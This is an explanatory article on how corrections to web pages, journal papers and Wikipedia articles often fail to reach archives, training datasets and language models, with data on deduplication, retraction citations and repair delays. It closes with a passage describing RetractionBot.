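# How errors in AI-written text are corrected, and whether the corrections reach the models trained on it

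## How does a published text become training data, and what can a correction change?

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this from a training corpus, which can contain trillions of words, most of them copied from public web pages. Many of those pages contain mistakes, and people correct some of them. For example, a journal may publish an erratum, a Wikipedia editor may rewrite a sentence, or a company may change a number on its website without announcing it. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have written a substantial share of new web pages, so one model's error can end up in a later model's corpus.

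A correction changes the page where it is made, but the model learned from an earlier copy, perhaps taken from a different site. Several processing steps lie between the page and the model, and a correction can get lost at any of them.

As an invented example, suppose a health website publishes a 400-word page about a drug in June 2026. A language model wrote the page, which gives the daily dose as 50 mg instead of the correct 5 mg. Five other sites copy it word for word. At the end of July, a pharmacist complains and the first site corrects the dose, but nobody tells the other five.

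### From the page to the dataset

Some large AI companies crawl the web themselves. Many others who build training corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived public web pages since 2007. A Mozilla audit cited by Search Engine Journal found that 64% of the language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on Common Crawl data in some form. Newer models still use it. For example, the corpus in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes Common Crawl data up to October 2025.

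Common Crawl collects a new set of web pages about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawl that ran from 7 to 20 August and collected 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Each crawl covers only a sample of the web. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler generally takes a random subset of a site's pages and visits well-connected pages first. Sites can also refuse access. Search Engine Journal found only three records from bbc.com in the July 2026 crawl, because the crawler was refused permission. A publisher that refuses access keeps both the errors and the corrections on its own site out of the archive, but the crawler can still collect copies of its articles from other sites.

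In August, a month after the first capture of the drug page, the crawler at best revisits all six addresses and collects one page with 5 mg and five with 50 mg. It may just as easily miss the first site and collect only wrong copies. The July archive still holds the first site's page as it stood before the pharmacist complained. Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for a removal, staff filter the address out of later crawls and hide it from the public search tools, but they leave the old file unchanged.

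Next, a program extracts the main text from each archived page. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a widely used corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They found that a model learned more from text that a dedicated extraction tool had cleaned of menus and other boilerplate than from Common Crawl's own plain-text files. Such extraction keeps a corrected number in the body of an article, but may remove a correction notice in a banner or sidebar along with the menus.

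Filters then remove most of the text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe this in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, and they released the training data along with the models. They started with 252.6 billion captured documents and removed 84.6% of them using rules on spam and adult sites, length, stray symbols, repetition and language. None of these rules tests whether a text is accurate. More sophisticated filters may not catch errors either. For an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a language model grade pages on a five-point scale, with points for relevance, coherence and a clear style but none specifically for accuracy, so a fluent page with a wrong dose could score well.

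### What deduplication does to a corrected page

The web is full of copies. *CuraWeb* (2026) cut 184.9 billion crawled documents to 41.4 billion just by removing word-for-word duplicates. Dataset builders also remove near-copies, so a corrected page may be discarded because it closely resembles the uncorrected version.

FineWeb detects duplicates with MinHash, the usual method. A program breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and passes every sequence through 112 hash functions, which turn text into numbers. It keeps the smallest number from each function. The probability that two documents share any one of these numbers equals their similarity, *s*, which is the fraction of all distinct sequences in the two documents that appear in both. The program divides the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least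 one group. The probability of a match is therefore 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Changing 50 to 5 alters five of the drug page's 396 sequences. The old and new versions then share 391 sequences out of 401, so *s* is about 0.975, and the formula makes a match almost certain. The corrected page therefore joins its five wrong copies in one cluster. Penedo and colleagues keep one randomly chosen document per cluster, so the corrected page has a one in six chance of being kept. They also process each monthly crawl separately, so the July crawl contributes a document with 50 mg regardless of which document is kept from August. They chose to do this because when they removed duplicates across all crawls at once, models trained on the result hardly improved, and in the oldest crawl the remaining text was worse than the text they had removed. Their decision was not based on how it would affect old versions of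 corrected pages.

A longer correction makes a match less likely. If the first site had also added a 200-word explanation of its mistake, *s* would fall to about 0.65 and the chance of a match to roughly 37%. More often than not, the corrected page would then be kept as a separate document, alongside one that still has the error.

Ettinger and colleagues instead remove duplicates across all crawls and, from each cluster of near-copies, keep the document with the latest crawl date. This favours corrections, since a page's newer capture replaces its older one. But the crawl date is when the crawler fetched the page, which may have little to do with when anyone last changed the text. If the crawler fetches the corrected page on 8 August and an uncorrected copy on 19 August, the copy with the wrong dose is kept. Sorting by publication date would also be hard. In a sample of 490,000 pages for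 Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only about 10% to 15% had a publication date in their code.

*MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, describes a corpus that grows monthly, with each new crawl compared against the text already collected. In such a scheme, if the program drops the newer of two similar pages, it discards a corrected page that is too similar to the faulty version. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps one document per cluster but records how many copies there were. Its builders use that count to decide which documents to repeat in training, so an error that was copied can get extra weight even after the copies are removed.

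### From the dataset to the model

The resulting corpus is a set of snapshots with different dates. The web pages used for Olmo 3 run to the end of 2024, while its separate copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. If someone corrected a Wikipedia article between those dates, the corrected version can enter the corpus only through the web crawl. The builders also repeat highly rated text up to seven times, using a classifier that, again, scores quality without checking facts.

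Next, in pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. A passage with 50 mg and another with 5 mg each make their own figure more probable, and the procedure has no separate step for recognising that one passage corrects the other.

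Developers then train the model further on smaller, selected collections of text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, including 3 billion tokens of questions and answers generated from Wikipedia. Generated text like this can repeat an error from the original page in new wording, which a duplicate filter would not match to that page. After midtraining, developers train the model on example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with checkable results before releasing it. The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again.

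Many systems add retrieval, in which software looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it can give the corrected drug page to a model that learned the wrong dose. However, the search may just as easily return one of the five copies.

### Three places for one error

By this point the wrong dose can exist in three places: on the original page, in copies of it (on other sites, in archive files, in datasets) and in a model's weights. When the first site corrects the dose, only the original page changes. The sites that copied it don't automatically receive the correction, and the archives and datasets are fixed files. The weights contain no passage that an editor could find and correct, and retraining a model to fix one page is impractical. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the two stages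 after it took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) shows the same separation in real corpora. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and searched several training corpora for matching text. The corpus of RedPajama, an open model, included a direct copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were older versions from web crawls. The filters missed some duplicates that differed by as little as a few spaces. When the researchers tested how well the model predicted each monthly version, it did best on those from mid-2019.

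That measurement covers whole articles, so it doesn't show which version of a particular fact the model would give in an answer. It does show that a current copy added to a corpus does not necessarily outweigh the old ones. Repeating the newer copy can change that. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus that repeats its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, fitted the March 2020 versions best.

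### What each kind of correction does to the text

How much of a correction can reach the training data depends on its form. The simplest form is a page revision, which replaces old text with new text at the same address. Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions in a public revision history, but an ordinary website doesn't have to.

Scientific journals have stricter customs. An erratum, or corrigendum, changes part of an article and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Corrections and Version Control*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) calls on journals to publish a notice detailing the changes, post a new version of the article, and archive the old versions. Any old version that remains online should point prominently to the new one. Some journals skip the notice. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* lists 46 corrections that resulted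 from its authors' reports, one of which began as a "stealth correction", with a new image and no announcement. A crawler that visits after a stealth correction collects the right content, just as it would after an announced one, but anyone who holds an older copy has no way of learning that it is out of date.

A retraction withdraws the whole publication because readers cannot rely on its findings. The text usually stays readable. The journal JARCS's *Corrections and Retraction* policy, for example, provides for a "Retracted" watermark on the article and a note with the reason. Under BMJ's *Correction and retraction policies*, however, a retraction note replaces the text of a paper published only online so far, ahead of its issue. ICMJE also allows retraction with republication for honest mistakes that change a paper's conclusions but leave the underlying science valid.

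Other measures add a notice to the original without changing it. An expression of concern is a journal's warning that an article may be unreliable. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics recommends one when concerns are credible but editors lack the information to decide on a correction or retraction. The warning is provisional, and *La retractación de artículos científicos* lists its possible outcomes as a correction, a retraction, or a statement that the doubts are resolved. An attached note, such as a Community Note under a post on X, also leaves the original unchanged but can state that it is wrong. Common Crawl (2024) lists known faults in its archives on an errata page. A notice beside the August 2026 crawl warns that very large files are cut off at 5 MiB, but someone who downloads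 only the archive files never sees it.

The form of the correction determines which number a crawler collects from the drug page. After a revision, the page contains 5 mg. After a retraction that leaves the text up, it still contains 50 mg, and the withdrawal is recorded in the training data only if the notice survives text extraction. If a note is attached instead, the crawler may collect both numbers, or only the wrong one if the note is elsewhere.

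### Who wrote it, and does it still stand?

Labels could in principle help dataset builders sort such pages. Two kinds are often confused. A provenance label records where a text came from, including whether AI wrote it. A status label records whether the text is current, corrected or withdrawn.

The drug page shows why an authorship label and a status label can't replace each other. A label reading "written with AI" would be accurate both in June, when the dose was wrong, and in August, when it was right. Software that estimates authorship from the text has the same limit. The detector that Pew Research Center ran on its sample scores how far a page appears to be AI-written, and a correct page can score as high as a dangerous one. A status label would distinguish the June version from the August one, whether AI or a person had written them.

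Scholarly publishing has a developed system for recording an article's status. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from an American standards body, covers how publishers should record, pass on and display the fact that an article has lost its standing. The record travels as metadata, structured information that accompanies a text without being part of it, so it may not reach a language model trained on the text. *CORTEX* (2026) compares the processing behind several well-known web corpora, including FineWeb and C4, and marks all of them as extracting no metadata from the page. FineWeb stores each document's web address and crawl date, so a builder could check whether the first health site has since changed its page. The five copies are at five other addresses, none of which has a correction to find.

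## Does a retraction or erratum stop an error from being used?

Retracting a paper doesn't stop other authors from citing it, and only about one in twenty later citations mentions the retraction. Researchers can measure this because journals announce retractions publicly and scientific articles list their sources. Errata are much harder to trace.

### From complaint to notice

A retraction usually begins when someone reports a problem to the journal, such as a reader who can't reproduce a result, an author who has found a mistake, or a volunteer who searches papers for manipulated images. An editor decides whether the concern is plausible and asks the authors for an explanation. If misconduct is possible, the authors' university may open its own investigation. If the editor decides to retract the article, the journal publishes a notice, marks the original and informs the databases that list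 it.

One such database is PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Another, run by the news site Retraction Watch, covers all fields and contained over 68,000 retractions by November 2026, according to the site's *Weekend reads*. Journals retracted more than 10,000 articles in 2023, which TUHH (2026), a technical university in Hamburg, calls a record. Retraction Watch's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, welcomes the increase because "it means that the record is being cleaned up," as he told The Scientist for *Rising Retraction Rates*, though the article adds that misconduct may be growing too.

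The average retraction comes about two and a half years after publication. 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, gives 2.4 years, based on Retraction Watch's data. Hartley Belmar (2025), in *Citations After Retraction*, found a mean of 2.5 years but a median of one year, because a few very late retractions raise the mean. In 2020, for example, a publisher retracted a paper from 1975.

These figures combine the time before anyone noticed the problem with the time the journal took to act. The two are hard to separate because, as 文 notes, journals rarely disclose when they first heard of a problem. The journal's response alone can take years. Retraction Watch reported in 2026 that a BMJ Group journal retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns. A Lancet journal took nearly two years to retract a COVID-19 paper whose own authors had asked for a correction, according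 to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025).

In November 2026, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed in *Corrections and Retractions* that editors assess a concern about a paper within 4 weeks. By week 12, editors should have published a final or interim notice or be deciding what to do, and they should resolve most cases by week 25. The Committee on Publication Ethics asks only for a prompt response. The Academies also want editors to review a paper's reliability separately from any misconduct inquiry, which would let them retract an unreliable paper before a university decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

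Meeting these deadlines would shorten only the wait after someone complains. To find errors sooner, the Academies recommend that journals look for them, for example by monitoring social media and websites where researchers discuss published papers.

### How authors cite retracted papers

Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, carried out the first database-wide study of this kind. They found 169,434 citations of the 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020. To see what the citing authors had written, they searched about two million open-access articles in PubMed Central, an archive of full articles, and found 48,134 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited one of the retracted papers. Of these, 13,252 came from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction. They chose this cut-off so that, on average, the citing authors could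 have seen the retraction notice before submitting their own work.

A program then searched each of these passages for the word "error" and for forms of "retract" and "withdraw". It also looked for forms of "retract" and "withdraw" in the five sentences on either side, and flagged articles that cited the retraction notice. The researchers checked every match by hand, since phrases such as "withdrawal symptoms" and "error rate" don't refer to retractions. If an article acknowledged the retraction once, they counted all its citations of that paper as acknowledging it. Even so, only 722 of the 13,252 passages (5.4%) counted as acknowledging a retraction.

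This method would miss an author who called a paper "discredited" without using any of the search words. The undercount is probably small, though, because the earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider review found similar rates. One classified 685 citations of retracted dentistry papers by tone and found that 37 acknowledged the retraction, also 5.4%. In a study from 1990, before most researchers searched the literature online, 5 out of 178 did, or 2.9%.

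Citations acknowledge a retraction much more often when the paper is notorious. The best-known example is Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which the journal retracted in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. One study found that 38% of citations to it from 2005 to 2010 acknowledged the retraction, and 72% from 2011 to 2018. For two retracted COVID-19 papers, 95 of 200 citations did. Authors do mention retractions they have heard about in the news, but few are reported there.

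It is less clear how much a retraction reduces citations. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, the average paper had 12.9 citations from before the year of its retraction and 6.2 from after it. But the two periods differ in length, and most papers attract fewer citations as they age. Hsiao and Schneider therefore compared the retracted papers with others that had the same publication years and citation counts. Between 2013 and 2020, the share of papers still attracting citations fell from 80% to 25% for the retracted group and from 60% to 26% for the others. Both declines are partly an artefact, because a paper that nobody cited in 2020 may still attract citations later. An earlier study that they cite compared equal periods before and after retraction and found fewer citations afterwards for 240 of 250 papers, though ageing could explain some of that too.

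Hsiao and Schneider also examined where in an article the citations appeared. The share in introductions rose from 24% before retraction to 30% after, and the share in methods sections fell from 7% to 5%. They conclude from these positions that retraction did not change how authors used the papers, but they did not compare what the citing sentences claimed before and after retraction.

### A larger count from 2026

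Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched every retraction in Retraction Watch's database with OpenCitations, an open index of which works cite which, and found 979,533 citations of 46,425 retracted papers. Of the citations with a usable date, 323,756 (33.4%) came after the retraction. The median number of post-retraction citations per paper was three, and two thirds of the papers had five or fewer.

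The share of citations that followed the retraction ranged from 18.7% to 45.0%, depending on where Thornhill drew the line between "before" and "after". Under Hsiao and Schneider's rule, which starts counting in the year after the retraction, it was 28.1%, close to the 27.5% of citing passages in their own study. Retraction Watch's database also includes papers that journals corrected or flagged with an expression of concern but never retracted, and including them would raise Thornhill's count by more than a third. Hartley Belmar's preliminary figure is 56%, higher than Thornhill's share under any rule, but the one-page summary doesn't explain how the citations were counted, so a third is the better-documented estimate.

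Thornhill's dates also help test whether authors cited the paper because they had finished their articles before the retraction appeared. Medical journals take a median of 224 days from submission to publication, according to a study that Hsiao and Schneider cite. A tenth of the later citations appeared within 76 days of the retraction, and most of the citing authors could hardly have known about it. But half appeared more than 614 days after the retraction, and a quarter more than 1,541 days after. Slow publication can't explain most of those.

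Retracted papers are also used outside journals. Retraction Watch reported in 2026 that just over 400 US patents cite them, and they appear in Wikipedia articles and chatbot answers.

### Does each of these citations spread an error?

Journals retract some papers for reasons other than false findings, such as plagiarism, duplicate publication of the same study, or the journal publishing the paper by mistake. A claim cited from such a paper may still be true. Baas (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, excluded retractions that were clearly not due to author error, and cautioned that even the rest don't always signify misconduct.

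This objection applies to perhaps a quarter of the citations to retracted papers. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct Accounts for the Majority of Retracted Scientific Publications*, reviewed 2,047 retracted papers listed in PubMed. They attributed 43% of the retractions to fraud or suspected fraud, 21% to error, 14% to duplicate publication and 10% to plagiarism. If later citations are spread across these groups in similar proportions, about three quarters of them are to papers retracted for reasons other than duplication or plagiarism, mostly fraud or error. Duplicates can also do harm, since a review that pools the results of several trials may count the same patients twice.

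The mix has probably changed since 2012. Journals now retract papers in batches of hundreds after discovering manipulated peer review or the work of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. According to *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), such batches can skew the yearly statistics. They also affect citation counts. In Thornhill's data, 51% of the 2024 citations of papers retracted in 2023 or 2024 went to one publisher, Hindawi, which had retracted thousands of papers over manipulated review. A claim in one of these papers may be true, but no independent reviewer has properly checked it, and an author who cites it as evidence gives it more weight than it deserves.

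Not every citation of a fraudulent paper repeats its false result. An author may cite it only to show that others have worked on the topic. The roughly 95% of later citations that didn't acknowledge the retraction gave readers no warning, but the number that passed on a false statement must be lower.

### Why authors miss the notice

An author may miss a retraction after reading the paper on a preprint server, in a university repository or on a colleague's website, where the journal's retraction mark may not appear. The standards body NISO acknowledges that a publisher may not know where all the copies are. A PDF saved on somebody's laptop is even harder for the publisher to mark as retracted.

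NISO found that publishers handle retractions in different ways, and that a publisher's practice may change over time. Some give the notice and the retracted paper the same DOI, the permanent identifier that software uses to find an article, so a search for one can lead to the other. Some delete the paper's database record instead of updating it. Others take down the web version but leave the PDF available. Journals also vary in how much detail they give about their reasons, sometimes because they need a university's consent to mention its findings of misconduct. NISO warns that people and software may treat the absence of a stated concern as a sign that there was none.

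Researchers often reuse saved references for years. If they saved a reference before the paper was retracted, they may never open the journal's page again and see the notice. By January 2023, the reference managers EndNote, Papers and Zotero and the library service LibKey had retraction alerts based on Retraction Watch's database, according to its *Weekend reads* (2023). These alerts reach only people who use the software, and authors still cited already retracted papers 50,629 times in 2024, by Thornhill's count.

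An author can also pick up the claim from an article that cites the retracted paper. One study that Hsiao and Schneider describe followed a single retracted paper through two generations of citations. It found 35 articles that had described the paper's methods or results after the retraction, and 161 later citations of those articles. In 23 of the 161, the authors relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly, so an alert about retracted references would not have helped them.

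Journals publish a retraction notice separately from the original article, under its own title and often in a later issue. A reader who finds the original through a search engine will see that it was retracted only if the publisher has clearly marked it or linked it to the notice.

### What NISO asks of publishers

NISO's recommendation addresses mainly the second and fourth of these causes. It leaves the decision to retract to editors. Once they have made it, the publisher should:

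- add "RETRACTED:" to the start of the article's title, in the text and in the metadata. The colon matters, because it separates a retracted paper from one whose title merely begins with the word, such as "Retracted Teeth";
- put a watermark on the PDF, with the retraction date on the first page and in a running header;
- publish the notice free of charge, and link it to the article in both directions;
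- send the new status in machine-readable form to the databases and archives that received the original.

NISO also defines 23 metadata fields for the retracted paper and 20 for the notice. It classes eight in each set as essential, and these are enough to identify the paper and link it to its notice. The reason for the retraction is only a recommended field, so a database can include every essential field without showing whether a paper was retracted because its trial was fabricated or because it duplicated another paper.

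The change to the title is probably the most useful measure for anyone who copies the text later. A watermark or a linked notice is easy to lose, but a title normally stays with the article and appears in the reference lists of papers that cite it. Copies made before the retraction will still have the old title, so NISO asks publishers to consider notifying preprint servers and repositories. Where feasible, publishers should also inform the people responsible for works that depend heavily on the retracted paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. Those people then decide whether to change anything.

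All of this is voluntary, and there is little evidence yet on whether it works. Bakker (2025), who co-chaired the group that wrote the recommendation, reported a year after it appeared that about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction (*NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*), but that figure comes from studies of older citations, so it doesn't test the new practice.

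### When people know about the correction

Better notices would help authors who don't know about a retraction. But even people who have read a correction may keep using the withdrawn claim, a tendency psychologists call the continued influence effect.

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, demonstrated the effect with a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read a series of short messages, one of which reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet. A later message corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty. Some participants read the correction almost immediately, others read it only after several more messages, and a control group never read about paint or gas. Everyone then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions.

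Participants who had read the correction still mentioned the paint and gas more often than the control group did, although most could recall that the closet was empty. An immediate correction worked no better than a late one. In another experiment, participants relied less on the withdrawn detail if they were also given arson as an alternative explanation for the fire. A denial alone left them without a cause, so they tended to use the one they had already read about.

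The participants were reading a short story in a laboratory, and a scientist checking sources for an article has more time and more reason to be careful. The citation studies also don't show whether an author forgot a retraction, disregarded it, or never heard of it. Still, the experiment suggests that retractions have a particular weakness, because they typically withdraw a finding without replacing it, whereas an erratum usually supplies the right number.

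### Errata

Readers who see an erratum can therefore replace the error with the correction, but they have less reason to look for an erratum than for a retraction. A retraction affects whether an author should cite the paper at all. After an erratum, the paper is still valid, and authors can properly cite it without mentioning the correction.

Suppose an erratum to a drug trial report corrects the daily dose in one table from 50 mg to 5 mg. The trial's conclusions stand, so other authors continue to cite it. One of them works from a PDF saved before the erratum and copies the wrong dose. This citation looks the same in the reference list as the correct ones, so a researcher would have to compare the citing sentence with both versions of the table to find the error. Counting acknowledgements, as Hsiao and Schneider did for retractions, wouldn't work, because most authors who don't mention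 the erratum have done nothing wrong.

The systems built for retractions also give errata less attention. NISO's recommendation excludes errata from its scope, although it notes that the same minimum metadata could be useful for them. On 8 September 2026, Retraction Watch's database listed 66,764 retractions and 1,509 corrections, far fewer corrections than journals publish. One of the corrected papers described an early PCR test for COVID-19. Thornhill found that a careless count of citations to retracted work would include 6,379 citations of this paper, though the journal never retracted it.

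Some errors never get an erratum because authors are reluctant to ask for one. Randy Schekman, the cell biologist who chairs the National Academies committee, spoke of a huge psychological barrier to correcting honest mistakes. The committee wants journals and universities to treat corrections as a normal part of research and to keep them clearly separate from findings of misconduct.

The Academies soon had to correct the committee's own report. They had planned to release it on 19 November 2026 but paused after learning that some references gave authors the wrong first names. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), staff had added references during revisions, and nobody had given them a final check. Staff then verified every citation, corrected the names and rescheduled the release for 24 November.

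## How long do known errors survive on Wikipedia?

A reader who finds a mistake on Wikipedia can usually fix it in a minute, but how soon someone does depends heavily on the kind of error. Volunteers flag most hoax articles within an hour of first checking them. When an article cites a retracted paper without noting the retraction, the median time to a fix is more than three and a half years.

### Dating an error and its repair

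Researchers can measure these delays because Wikipedia stores every version of an article with the time of each edit. Suppose an editor copies the wrong dose of 50 mg from the invented health website into a Wikipedia article on 10 June. On 1 July, a second editor tags the sentence "better source needed", and on 1 August a third corrects the dose to 5 mg. The revision history would show that the error lasted 52 days, 31 of them after the flag.

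To measure how long thousands of errors survive, researchers need to know which text is wrong, and they can't learn that from a list of an article's old versions. Two studies therefore used errors that other people had already identified. One looked at articles that editors had deleted as hoaxes, and the other looked at citations to papers that journals had retracted.

Some errors remain uncorrected when a study ends. If researchers leave them out, corrections look faster than they are, because the errors that last longest are the most likely to be excluded. Survival analysis, a set of methods widely used in medical research, avoids this by including each uncorrected error for as long as the researchers could observe it.

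In a hypothetical study of five errors, editors repair three, after 100, 300 and 400 days. The other two are still unrepaired when the study ends, one after 200 days and the other after 500.

- On day 100, editors repair one of the five, which leaves 80% open.
- By day 300, the 200-day case has dropped out, since nobody knows what happened to it later. Editors repair one of the remaining three, so the share still open falls by a third, to 53%.
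- On day 400, they repair one of the last two, and the share falls to 27%.

These percentages form a survival curve when plotted against time. The median survival time is when the curve first reaches or drops below 50%, which here is 400 days. Counting only the three repaired errors would have given a median of 300 days.

Researchers also compare groups of errors by their hazard, the rate at which editors fix the remaining errors at any given moment. A hazard ratio of 2 means this rate is twice as high in one group as in the other.

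### Hoax articles

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 Wikipedia articles that an editor had flagged as hoaxes and that volunteers had then deleted. These were whole articles about things that didn't exist, such as "Balboa Creole French", a language supposedly spoken on an island in California.

Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new articles in a process called patrol. Kumar and colleagues found that these volunteers check 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. They measured a hoax's survival time from this check until an editor flagged the article as a hoax. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour, which in practice means during patrol. The share rose to only 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month, and about 1% of the hoaxes lasted for more than a year.

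Only 8% of the hoaxes, or about 1,700 articles, survived the first day, but half of those lasted at least another month and 18% at least another year. Patrollers had already removed the obvious hoaxes, and finding the rest depended largely on a reader becoming suspicious.

Readers aren't very good at spotting hoaxes. Kumar and colleagues showed paid raters pairs of Wikipedia articles, one a successful hoax and the other genuine, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. The raters were right 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoax was more often the longer one.

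This record looks fast for the typical hoax but slow when measured by the total time that hoaxes spend online. Out of every 100 hoaxes, the 90 that editors flag within an hour of patrol survive for less than four days combined after patrol, while the one that lasts over a year survives for more than 365 days. Readers are therefore much more likely to come across a long-lived hoax than the small number of such hoaxes suggests, and 24 hoaxes received over 10,000 views each. Long-lived hoaxes are also more likely to be copied, because a monthly crawl will miss most hoaxes that last an hour but has about a dozen chances to collect one that lasts a year.

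The 90% figure also covers only hoaxes that somebody discovered. Kumar and colleagues ran a detection program on Wikipedia's revision history, and it flagged an article about Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur. An editor confirmed that the article was a hoax and deleted it after 6 years and 11 months. The true share of long-lived hoaxes must be higher than the study's 1%, but nobody knows by how much.

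The researchers left out false claims in otherwise sound articles because these are hard to find. A wrong dose in a long article about a real drug might last much longer than a hoax, because patrollers check new articles but not every later edit. The study also predates today's language models and Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text, so patrol may work differently now.

### Citations to retracted papers

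Hoaxes go unidentified for most of their time on Wikipedia. Editors deleted 88% of flagged hoaxes within a day of flagging them and 99% within a month. When a journal retracts a paper, it announces the problem, but on another website, so a Wikipedia editor has to connect the announcement to the article that cites the paper.

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, measured how long citations of retracted papers stay on Wikipedia. They matched Retraction Watch's database with a record of the papers that Wikipedia pages link to, and found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 pages of the English Wikipedia. Counting each paper once per page, this made a total of 1,181 citations. They then searched all 824,079 versions of these pages for the papers' titles and DOIs to find when each citation was added and whether it was later removed.

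In 28.4% of the cases, the Wikipedia article mentioned the retraction from the time it first cited the paper. The other 845 citations (71.6%) needed repair. Editors had added 608 of them before the retraction and 237 afterwards without mentioning it. Shi and colleagues suspect that some who cited a paper after its retraction relied on saved PDFs or copied the reference from another publication, as researchers also do when writing articles.

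The researchers measured how long each citation went unrepaired, starting from the date of the retraction, or from the date an editor added the citation if that was later. They excluded 83 cases that editors had repaired before the official retraction. Editors had repaired 484 of the other 762 by 24 October 2024, when data collection ended, leaving 278 unrepaired.

The median time to repair a citation was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. After 1,000 days, an estimated 67% of the citations had still not been repaired. The oldest unrepaired citation had been on Wikipedia for 6,107 days, nearly 17 years. Any copy of Wikipedia that a dataset builder made while a citation was unrepaired would include the unrepaired text.

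These figures depend on what counts as a repair. Shi and colleagues counted only changes that a reader of the article's main text would notice. An editor had to remove the citation or add a warning beside it, such as a sentence about the retraction or a "better source needed" tag. A warning in the reference list didn't count, because many readers never look there. Some of the 278 open citations may therefore have had a clear notice at the bottom of the page, and the median would be shorter if such notices had counted.

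Their definition is also generous because they counted a citation as removed once the paper was gone from the text and the references, even if the sentence it had supported was still there. Anyone who copies such an article still copies the claim.

The delay also varied widely between fields. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences and 724 in the social sciences, though the social sciences figure is based on only 60 citations. It was 1,846 days (about five years) in the health sciences and 2,720 days (nearly seven and a half years) in the life sciences.

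The result for health is surprising because Wikipedia has a volunteer group, WikiProject Medicine, that maintains its medical articles. Shi and colleagues think the group may have too many old references to monitor. A medical article can cite dozens of papers, and a journal might retract any of them years later.

### Does it matter if such citations are rare?

Wikipedia cites about 1.6 million scientific papers, and fewer than 0.1% of them have been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Laura Kurek, who studies how Wikipedia's volunteers maintain articles about the war in Ukraine, told Retraction Watch that the median delay was substantial but that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right" because people keep maintaining it.

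Shi replied that the share is even lower, at 0.034%, but only reflects how rare retractions are across science. The study's field-by-field comparison supports this. If editors were good at avoiding unreliable research, Wikipedia should cite a smaller proportion of retracted papers than of other papers. It didn't in any of the four fields. The two proportions were almost equal in the physical sciences, while in the health sciences Wikipedia cited 2.2% of retracted papers and 0.64% of others.

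This could happen even with careful editing. Retracted papers often attract more attention online than other papers, so editors are more likely to hear about them, and editors added about half of the citations before the retraction. But it still means the low overall share isn't evidence that Wikipedia filters out bad science.

Kurek's figure shows that a reader who checks a random scientific reference on Wikipedia will hardly ever find a retracted paper, but it doesn't measure how long repairs take. A third of the citations that needed repair were still uncorrected when the study ended.

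Shi and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia articles citing retracted papers without mentioning the retraction had received over 250 million views by October 2024. They used a cruder keyword search for this estimate, and it counts views of the whole article, so many of those visitors would never have reached the sentence citing the retracted paper.

### What makes a repair more likely

The strongest predictor of a quick repair was a flag from RetractionBot, a program that looks for retracted papers in Wikipedia's references. *RetractionBot is back to life!* (Headbomb, 2024) traces the bot's origins to 2012, when a volunteer searched PubMed for retractions and found 138 papers that Wikipedia cited. Editors created a warning template and began adding it to articles, partly by hand. In 2018, another volunteer wrote the first version of the bot to add the template automatically. It ran for only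 a few months because it wrongly flagged several medical reviews as retracted and its author never fixed the problem. A new maintainer had revived it by June 2024.

The bot downloads Retraction Watch's database and compares the identifiers of the retracted papers with those in Wikipedia's references. When it finds a match, it adds a red notice to the reference, with a link to the retraction. It now also flags papers under an expression of concern.

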